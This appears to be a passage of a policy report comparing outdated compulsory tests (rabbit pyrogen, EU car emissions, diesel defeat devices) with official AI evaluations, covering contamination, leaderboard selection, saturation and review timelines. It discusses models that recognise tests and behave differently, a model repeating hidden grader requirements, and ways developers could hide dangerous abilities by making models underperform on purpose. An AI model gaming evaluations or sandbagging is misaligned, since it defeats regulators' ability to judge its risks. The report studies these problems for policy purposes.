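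The need for international agreement slowed another improvement. European experts began discussing a synthetic substitute for horseshoe crab blood in 2006, but it took more than a decade to collect enough data for the Pharmacopoeia to publish a method using it, in 2020. The Commission also wanted to add the substitute to its main chapter on endotoxin testing, but it needed consent from the US and Japan because Europe had harmonized that chapter with them. The substitute has since become one of the chapter's seven methods, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

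### The car test became less realistic as more depended on it

A new car model has to go through official testing before it can go on sale in the EU. To measure CO2 emissions, a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, which makes the results repeatable. For many years this test was called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators last amended in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU set mandatory limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with financial penalties, and used this older test to enforce them.

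The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared official emissions with what drivers' fuel use implied. The gap is:

gap = (real-world emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) gives the following averages for new cars in the EU, in grams of CO2 per kilometer. The real-world estimates are based on fuel records that drivers entered on a German website, and the gaps are calculated from the rounded averages.

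| Year | Official | Real-world estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
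| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over the period, while real emissions fell by only about 10%. People who record their fuel use on a website may not be typical drivers, but Tietge and colleagues found the same upward trend in the gap between official and real emissions in all 15 of their data sources, which covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. In the combined data, the gap was 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017.

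The gap grew by about one percentage point a year until 2007 and about three points a year from 2007 to 2015. This is consistent with the critics' argument that developers tailor their products to a test more closely when more depends on the result. The test had been official all along, so its status alone cannot explain the acceleration. The EU limits and the car taxes that many countries based on official emissions probably contributed by raising the stakes. Technology also changed. For example, systems that switch the engine off when a car stops save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

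### Legal tuning and fraud

Several studies that Tietge and colleagues cite attribute most of the growth to carmakers optimizing for the test and using loopholes in its rules. One important loophole concerned road load, the air and rolling resistance that the laboratory rollers simulate. Carmakers submitted their own figures, and independent testers measured higher resistance for the same cars. A lower figure makes the simulated drive easier and reduces official emissions. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to road load, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibility in the laboratory procedure. The two estimates may overlap. Laboratories also tested cars with the air conditioning turned off.

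Much of this was allowed, and ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) said its analysis was not meant to incriminate carmakers. A company that submitted more realistic figures would have had to spend more than its rivals to meet the same target.

In 2015 it emerged that some carmakers had installed software to cheat the laboratory tests (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). The software recognized test conditions, much as some AI models can tell when someone is evaluating them, and changed how the car ran. The scandal mainly concerned nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, which harm the lungs, rather than CO2. Most of the CO2 gap came from practices that the test procedure allowed, so to close it regulators had to change the procedure rather than just punish the fraud.

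### The new test narrowed the gap, which then widened again

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2018, though carmakers could still register some cars under the old test in 2019. Governments had been developing the procedure together for years before the scandal, and the ICCT was publishing research on it in 2013, although Clean Energy Wire presents the change as a response to the scandal. The scandal may have made the new procedure harder to delay or weaken.

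The WLTP gave more realistic results than the NEDC. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that earlier ICCT studies put the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions under the WLTP at about 8% in 2018, far below its peak under the NEDC. By 2022 the gap had grown to 14%. These figures cover conventional and hybrid cars but not plug-in hybrids.

Newer data from fuel meters inside the cars show a larger gap that is growing more slowly. Díaz and colleagues analyzed about 8 million cars and found that the gap for conventional and hybrid cars rose from 18% for those registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' own records for the same years show a gap of 11% to 12%, also rising slightly. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but WLTP has clearly not eliminated it.

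The result for plug-in hybrids was much worse. In 2021 their real emissions were 265% above the official figure, and by 2023 they were 401% above it, or about five times as high. The main reason is that WLTP assumes owners drive on electricity much more than they do. A carmaker can lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, even if customers rarely charge them. From 2018 to 2023, the official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their real emissions fell by only 1%.

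The EU is now better able to notice such a problem. New combustion and hybrid cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the European Commission must monitor the gap. The rules call for a more realistic assumption about plug-in hybrids in 2027. The Commission must also consider adjusting each carmaker's official emissions from 2030 to prevent the gap from growing. Officials who adopted an AI evaluation would need a similar continuing check on whether it predicts what it is supposed to predict, but real-world harm from AI is much harder to measure than fuel use.

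### What ended each test

| Test | Time until removal | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| General safety test, US | 19 years after the first of the modern exemptions | A routine rule change, with support from animal welfare advocates |
| Rabbit pyrogen test, Europe | 16 years after a full alternative, 39 after a partial one | Animal-welfare pressure and better laboratory methods |
| NEDC, EU | 5 years from the ICCT's first report on the gap to the first use of WLTP | International agreement on a new test, with added pressure from scandal |

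The last interval is not directly comparable with the others because it starts from public evidence of a fault rather than from an accepted alternative. Companies' interests also differed, since drug manufacturers gained little from the general safety test, while carmakers benefited from a test that made their cars look cleaner. A developer whose AI model passes an official safety test would, much like the carmakers, have reason to resist a stricter one.

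### How far these cases can support a general claim

These three tests are well known partly because they went badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often compulsory tests become obsolete or how long regulators usually take to replace them. Two of them are also animal tests for medicines, a field in which campaigners had a reason to document delay. The cases do show that a test can remain legally required after its justification is gone. This can happen, as with the rabbit test, because companies keep using the test specified in the standard for their product.

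These examples don't show that compulsory tests last longer than optional ones. The Hamilton depression scale also lasted for decades with no rule requiring it, though its main rival was not clearly better. A fair comparison would start with every test in a body of regulations, including those that regulators updated promptly.

Some outdated rules also do little harm. When the FDA removed a required test for mycoplasma, bacteria that can contaminate vaccines, it expected no measurable change in what manufacturers did, because they could already use other methods. An outdated test does less harm if the rules allow equivalent methods and companies find them practical.

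Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing program with government backing, has published safety ratings since 1997 and has repeatedly raised what a car must do to earn five stars, for example by adding tests of automatic braking. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 but none in 2017, when Euro NCAP judged the aging design by newer standards. The updates make ratings from different years harder to compare, and carmakers have to keep improving their cars to hold the same rating. Euro NCAP can make such changes partly because its ratings are separate from the legal minimum for selling a car. The Punto could stay on sale with no stars, whereas a regulator that tightened a compulsory test might have to take products off the market.

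## Whether official AI evaluations would become training targets

Carmakers could fit their cars to an official test because they knew exactly how the laboratory would run it. AI developers can go further, because a model can learn the answers if the test questions get into its training data or if developers train it on enough similar tasks. Developers can also build many versions of a model and release the one that scores best, or publish only favorable results. Researchers have documented all of this on unofficial tests, where good scores bring publicity and customers.

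### Test items in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of a science quiz and 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA result shows that hard questions can leak, although Esposito and Zhang expect them to leak less often than easy ones because specialists write them and fewer copies circulate.

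The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | −1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | −1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | −5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | −16.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score underestimates ability, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the count of leaks is probably too low, because it includes only items that a model reproduced in full.

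A leak raises a score only if the model uses it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect with 2,048 new coding tasks, each with four possible answers. A private list set the right answers, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess and would be right about 25% of the time. Singh trained two copies of each model, showing each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was about as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and 3 to 6 points remained when Singh changed their structure. A regulator therefore can't repair a leaked test just by rephrasing it. The effect may differ in size for an accidental leak in a leading model, because Singh used smaller models and repeated each answer dozens of times in training.

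Deliberate cheating would take little training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2%, but the contaminated model got more than half of that improvement with about 1% of the data. Larger models may benefit more from contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Magar and Schwartz, in which model size and repetition both increased how much models exploited test items they had seen.

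The hidden part of a test can leak as well. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computer tasks and grades the results with checks hidden from the agents. Schaeffer and Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, stated some of these hidden requirements as if they were its instructions in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found likely cases on 9 of 63 tasks for the new model and 1 for the old one. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for one task, a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, it gave the ranges for all four voices that the hidden test checked, although the task did not mention any.

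A model might know typical vocal ranges from music textbooks, and an automated judge did the counting. However, Schaeffer and Räuker also edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which general knowledge does not easily explain.

### Practice on tasks of the same form

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train for the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They trained the model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark but did not rise on a related test about detective stories. They call this shallow generalization, because the model gets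 better at the benchmark without getting better at the wider skill. The detective test is a weak comparison, though, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

This kind of training can happen by accident. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found an equivalent problem for every problem in MBPP, a basic programming test, and for 76% of those in a competitive programming test. The usual filters mostly detect matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

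Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that equivalents of benchmark questions make up about 4 in 10,000 training examples. When they mixed in MuSR equivalents at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo 3's actual data, so the experiment shows only how much equivalents could raise scores at that rate.

If agents have practiced too narrowly, small changes to familiar tasks should lower their scores. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on DeepSWE to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

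Overtraining may not explain all of that drop. Xiao and Cheng (2026) found in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that rewording one language test lowered scores by about 21 points even for models that had not trained on the original, because the new wording was harder for all models. Researchers can't tell how much of a drop is due to gaming unless they also test such models.

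Training on practice tasks can also build real skill. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks, and its score on DeepSWE, a separate benchmark, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. A regulator that saw a jump on its own test would need results from a different test to know whether the model had become more skilled or had only got better at that test.

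A gap between scores and usefulness can have causes other than training for the test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback. Some of the gap also reflects how little the tests checked.

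### The best of many versions

Visitors to Arena, a leaderboard formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like chess ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data covering 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published the result for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

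Every score depends partly on chance, so the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability even if nobody trained on the test. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so if a developer entered 27 identical copies, the best would on average score about 20 points above the model's true rating. That is enough to pass several rivals on a crowded leaderboard, though a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of direct comparisons.

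Arena argues more convincingly that people keep voting after a model's release, so the part of its score that came from luck fades. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also planned to label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that Arena's first replies ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

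A fixed official test would not keep collecting new votes. If a developer ran it privately on 27 versions of a model and submitted the best result, the part of that score due to luck would remain until somebody tested the model on new items.

Frequent testing also gives developers training data, because they see the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result does not show what would happen with human voters, because an AI judge scores Arena-Hard.

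### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also advertise scores from several models as if they came from one. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was critical of Meta by then, and his account of one release doesn't show how common the practice is.

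An official scheme could stop this more easily than it could stop training on similar tasks. It could tie every result to one identified version of a model, as the EMA did when it qualified AIM-NASH, and require developers to report every attempt. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes something similar without a regulator. Every leaderboard would publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks.

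### Stable rankings would not protect a pass mark

Older studies that rebuilt well-known tests are more reassuring. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by collecting new pictures in the same way as the original team. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, probably because the new pictures were slightly harder rather than because researchers had tuned their models to the old ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

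These studies are now dated, because the ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of pictures separate from the test, whereas developers now train language models on much of the web, where copies of the tests circulate.

Xiao and Cheng applied the same idea to 47 public language models by comparing their results on the original and reworded versions of four tests. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating, since one of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items fell 17 places on GSM8K when the wording changed. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among the public models was largely uniform, so it inflated scores without changing the order.

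However, their models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period. The leaks in the 2026 base models were uneven enough to move ERNIE from first to last. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found that suspicious gains were widespread but varied between models, so two similar scores may not be equally credible.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would be little help to a regulator that uses a pass mark. If contamination added ten points to every model's score, the order would stay the same, but a model with a true score of 86% would pass a test that required 95%. The regulator might also be unable to detect the contamination. Xiao and Cheng note that a dishonest developer can evade existing detection methods and that later training can hide the traces.

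### When a low score is the good one

Developers want high scores on coding and math tests but usually want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could delay a release.

| What the test measures | Result the developer wants | What gaming would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Useful ability, such as coding | High score | The model does better on the test than on similar real work |
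| Dangerous ability, such as weapons chemistry | Low score | The model can do more than the test reveals |
| Refusal of harmful requests | High refusal rate | The model refuses the listed requests but accepts others |

Training on leaked answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is, so developers have a reason to keep these items out of the training data. To get a low score, a developer could train the model to refuse or fail that type of question, test it with a weak prompt or report the lowest of several runs. A developer may also get a low score unintentionally if it elicits the model's capabilities poorly.

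Fresh questions expose a model that has memorized answers, but a model that holds back on old questions may hold back on new ones too. Outside testers would need enough access and time to try to draw out the hidden ability themselves.

Developers do not always have a clear incentive to score low. Honest chemists need much of the knowledge that DualChem tests, so a developer that sells to drug companies may want to advertise a high score. In the US, crossing the classified hacking threshold only makes a model eligible for a voluntary scheme, so its developer has less reason to hide the ability than it would under a ban. The studies of contamination and leaderboards examined tests on which developers wanted high scores, so they are a poor guide to what developers would do here.

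A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers' system cards, which describe the testing of new models, and reports by outside evaluators have included cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned the test. Such a remark does not prove that the model changed its behavior, but it makes a reassuring result less informative.

### A refusal rule with 500 published prompts

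Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and officials check this with 500 published prompts. China already uses refusal thresholds, but the figures here are invented. A developer's model refuses about 85% of harmful requests, both on the test and elsewhere, so it fails. The developer then trains it on the published prompts until it refuses 99% of them. It now passes, although it refuses only 87% of harmful requests it has not seen.

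An inspector could expose this with 500 fresh prompts of the same kind. The standard error measures how far a result typically strays from the true rate by chance:

standard error = √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.015

The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The inspector should expect around 435 refusals, give or take seven or eight, while the pass mark is 475. The model's true rate is more than five standard errors below the pass mark, so it would pass by luck less than once in a million attempts. Even with only 100 fresh prompts, it would fail about 99% of the time.

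A small shortfall is harder to detect. A model that refuses 94% of unseen requests should fail, but it would pass a fresh test of 500 prompts about one time in five. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied wholly or mainly on pass-or-fail rates, typically without the margins of error that would show how uncertain such results are.

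The calculation also assumes that the developer's training had little effect beyond the published prompts. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice can raise scores on unseen items from the same test. If the fresh prompts were in the same style as the old ones, the model might refuse nearly all of them and still comply with a harmful request made in another language or over a long conversation. The inspector would need to test new kinds of request to detect this.

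A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, so it would have passed a 95% rule on both. Using a collection of real chats, Yu and colleagues estimated that hateful requests were almost three times as common as self-harm requests. By their formula, the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones in every million queries. The formula does not account for how much harm each answer would do.

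### How drug trials differ

A drug cannot adapt to the endpoint of its trial. The pill patients take at home is chemically the same as the one in the trial, and it does not act differently because a doctor is about to fill in a rating scale. Drug companies can still improve their chances by choosing which patients to enroll, when to measure the result and who does the rating. They can also test many candidate drugs and select the ones that do best on an early measure.

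Most of these choices concern the trial rather than the drug, so regulators can examine them in the trial's plan. The placebo group also gives some protection. If a lenient rater scores everyone as improved, both groups look better and the difference between them doesn't necessarily grow. AI evaluations have no equivalent, because training for a test changes the product and there is no copy without that training to compare it with. An earlier version of the model can serve as a rough control only if it has not had the same exposure to the test.

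Fracture trials are also so expensive that no drug company will run 27 and report the best, whereas an AI developer can run a benchmark on every version it trains. Experience with drug endpoints may therefore make an official AI test look more resistant to gaming than it would be. The car tests are a closer match because carmakers could alter the product to suit the laboratory.

But AI regulators can quickly retest the same model with new test items, an advantage that San Joaquin and colleagues noted and the comparison with drugs leaves out.

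### Would official status add to the pressure?

No study cited here isolates the effect of official status on developers' behavior. Llama 4's private versions and SWE-bench Verified's contamination occurred even though no regulator had qualified the tests, so publicity and sales are enough to cause these problems. The simulation by Dave and colleagues included a regulator, but its main experiment did not vary whether the test had official status.

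Official status would probably add little to the pressure to train for a coding benchmark that already helps sell models. It could matter much more for a refusal test that few customers follow. If passing that test became a condition of selling a model, a developer just below the pass mark would gain a strong reason to train for it. The gap between cars' emissions in tests and on the road grew faster after the EU attached penalties to an existing test, although car taxes and technology changed too.

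An official test could also leak more widely even if nobody tried to cheat. Law firms and consultants would discuss its items, software companies would sell practice material, and web pages about the test would end up in training data. Keeping the test secret would avoid much of this.

Official status could also reduce some kinds of gaming. A regulator could punish false reports and demand a retest, which the operator of a private leaderboard usually cannot do. A pass mark gives developers no reason to push their scores far above it, whereas a public ranking rewards every extra point. Whether official status reduced gaming overall would depend on what a pass was worth and how likely inspectors were to catch a developer who had trained for the test.

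If a government made a test official and developers trained just enough to pass it, results would cluster slightly above the pass mark. This cluster should not appear in results from before the test became official or in results on new test items. To separate the effect of the law from that of publicity, researchers would also need a comparable test that was just as well known but had no official standing.

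## Whether AI evaluations saturate faster than regulators can replace them

A test can lose its value even if nobody games it, because models get better at the task. An official AI test would be useful for ranking the leading models only from the day an agency approves it until those models reach the top of the scale. The length of that period depends on how long benchmarks stay informative and how long an official review takes.

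### How long benchmarks stay informative

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only language model benchmarks, mainly ones that developers often report or researchers often cite. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. Saturation and stagnation are hard to distinguish in practice because researchers seldom know the highest attainable score.

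To measure saturation, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and compared it with the gap's standard error:

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the two models have the same score and falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows beyond what chance could explain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

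Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. A new benchmark therefore has a substantial chance of saturating within two years, but many old ones still separate the leading models. The figures may make old benchmarks look more durable than they were, because the sample excluded benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards, and researchers tend to stop updating the leaderboards of abandoned tests.

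The share of saturated benchmarks also depends on how one estimates the role of chance in the scores. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with 500 questions as if it had only about 22, the square root of 500, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.96, but the usual formula for 500 questions would give about 0.36. When they applied the usual formula to the whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in their original category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

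Benchmarks with hidden test items were about as saturated as public ones, but the study included only four with hidden items, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hiding the items helps prevent contamination, but it can't stop a model from becoming good at the task. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the formula assigns them a smaller standard error.

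### FrontierMath lasted less than two years

FrontierMath had almost every feature that might be expected to make a benchmark last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024 with original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. Scientific American reported that the best of the first models tested solved less than 2%.

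According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the top score rose to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model and reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, a separate set of 43 exceptionally hard problems.

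After 22 months, FrontierMath had little room left to rank the leading models. A score of 94% on its roughly 300 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Two models near that level would have to differ by roughly four points before anyone could be confident that one was better, and only six points remain above 94%.

Few people expected this. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel, yet models passed his 2026 figure a year early. He writes that one of his mistakes was misjudging what a low score means. Progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A regulator could make the same mistake and assume that a test on which every model scores 2% will last for years.

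Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. But an agency with a long review process would have to predict well over a year ahead whether a test will still be useful.

Some of the rise in scores probably came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error, but in May 2026 its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on June 12 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. A model could hardly have scored 94% on a test with so many faulty answers, so the scores from 2025 and September 2026 are not strictly comparable.

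### A review at the FDA's pace

If Epoch had submitted FrontierMath on launch day to an agency that worked like the FDA, the review targets would have been 3, 6 and 10 months, or 19 months in total. That excludes the developer's work between stages and the agency's initial checks, which Yang and colleagues found took the FDA another 27, 76 and 4 days on average.

The table shows when the agency would have reached a decision at various speeds, and how much time would have remained before September 2026. Only the last row includes the developer's work between stages.

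| Speed of review | Total time | Decision | Useful life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest recorded review at each stage | 11 months | October 2025 | 11 months |
| FDA's targets | 19 months | June 2026 | 3 months |
| Average review at each stage | 24.5 months | November 2026 | None |
| Average reviews and initial checks | 28 months | March 2027 | None |
| Average for a qualified outcome assessment, including the developer's work | 6 years | November 2030 | None |

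If the agency had met the FDA's target timelines, it would have approved the original FrontierMath in the same month that Epoch replaced it. Epoch replaced the benchmark because 42% of the problems needed correcting or removing. Qualification might have helped if a careful reviewer had found the errors sooner, but Epoch's own expert reviewers missed most of them, and an agency might have done no better.

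The averages come from few cases because only a handful of projects had reached the last stage. The six-year figure covers a slow group of projects. The qualified outcome assessments with known dates took between 4.3 and 8.4 years. All seven entered the process before Congress passed the 2016 law, and by October 2024 the FDA had not qualified any that entered afterward.

An AI agency would not have to be this slow. Much of the time in drug qualification goes to collecting data from patients, while researchers can run an automated benchmark on many models within days. Showing that a score predicts real harm takes longer because it requires experiments with people. Even so, an agency with enough staff could plausibly finish in much less than 19 months. The comparison is a strong argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but a weaker one against official review in general.

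FrontierMath also saturated unusually fast for a test on which models first scored so low. More than half of the newer benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample still separated the leading models. But FrontierMath was not unique. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, an older set of language tasks, within 18 months, according to Esposito and Zhang, though the test may have stayed informative a little longer because models can still differ after they overtake people. SWE-bench Verified, which dates from August 2024, would have fared worse than FrontierMath, because a review that met the FDA's targets would have ended in March 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI gave up the test.

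### How quickly unofficial tests are replaced

SWE-bench Verified was itself created to fix an earlier benchmark, the original SWE-bench from 2023, in which many problems were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 of those problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. In its later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not reliably solve in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One test, for instance, required a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

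OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, the successor it recommended.

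OpenAI acted after about six months of slow progress. It had a commercial reason to, since a developer can't advertise a better model with a test that rejects correct answers. But Epoch AI still has a page for the test, now labeled "Flawed".

FrontierMath was repaired even faster, with a corrected version out one month after the public warning. Under the FDA's rules, the original developer of a qualified tool can skip the first stage when correcting it, but the targets for the other two stages add up to 16 months. On that schedule, a correction submitted in June 2026 would have won approval in October 2027, more than a year after models saturated the test.

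Replacing a test with a harder one is more difficult than repairing it. An item in Epoch AI's *AI in math* suggests that designers of new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and questions on which human experts still beat AI. Two recent math tests each give up one.

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems that no human had solved by August 2026, from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so nobody needs to write an answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. The test is far from saturated, but it can't yet distinguish between the four systems that scored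 zero. Each problem may also be usable only once, because a published solution can end up in the training data of later models.

First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses ten new problems in each round, and the answers are hard to grade. For its third round, in October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade the answers of five systems. New problems reduce the risk of contamination, but scores still rose. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round, and that each of the ten was solved by at least one system. The graders still found weaknesses that were not visible in the number of correct answers. For example, only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately. A nearly saturated test can therefore become informative again if someone pays graders to measure something else about the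 same answers.

### What saturation does to a safety test

OpenAI also meant SWE-bench Verified to help with safety. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the company was tracking how well models could act on their own, and that the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of its "Medium" risk level for autonomy. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is, which harms the developer in a product announcement but could lead officials to underestimate the danger in a risk assessment.

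Saturation causes a different problem, because a test of dangerous ability is most useful when a model fails it. If testers have tried hard to draw out the model's abilities and it still can't do a simplified version of a task, it probably can't do the real one. A pass is harder to interpret, because the real task usually involves obstacles that the test leaves out.

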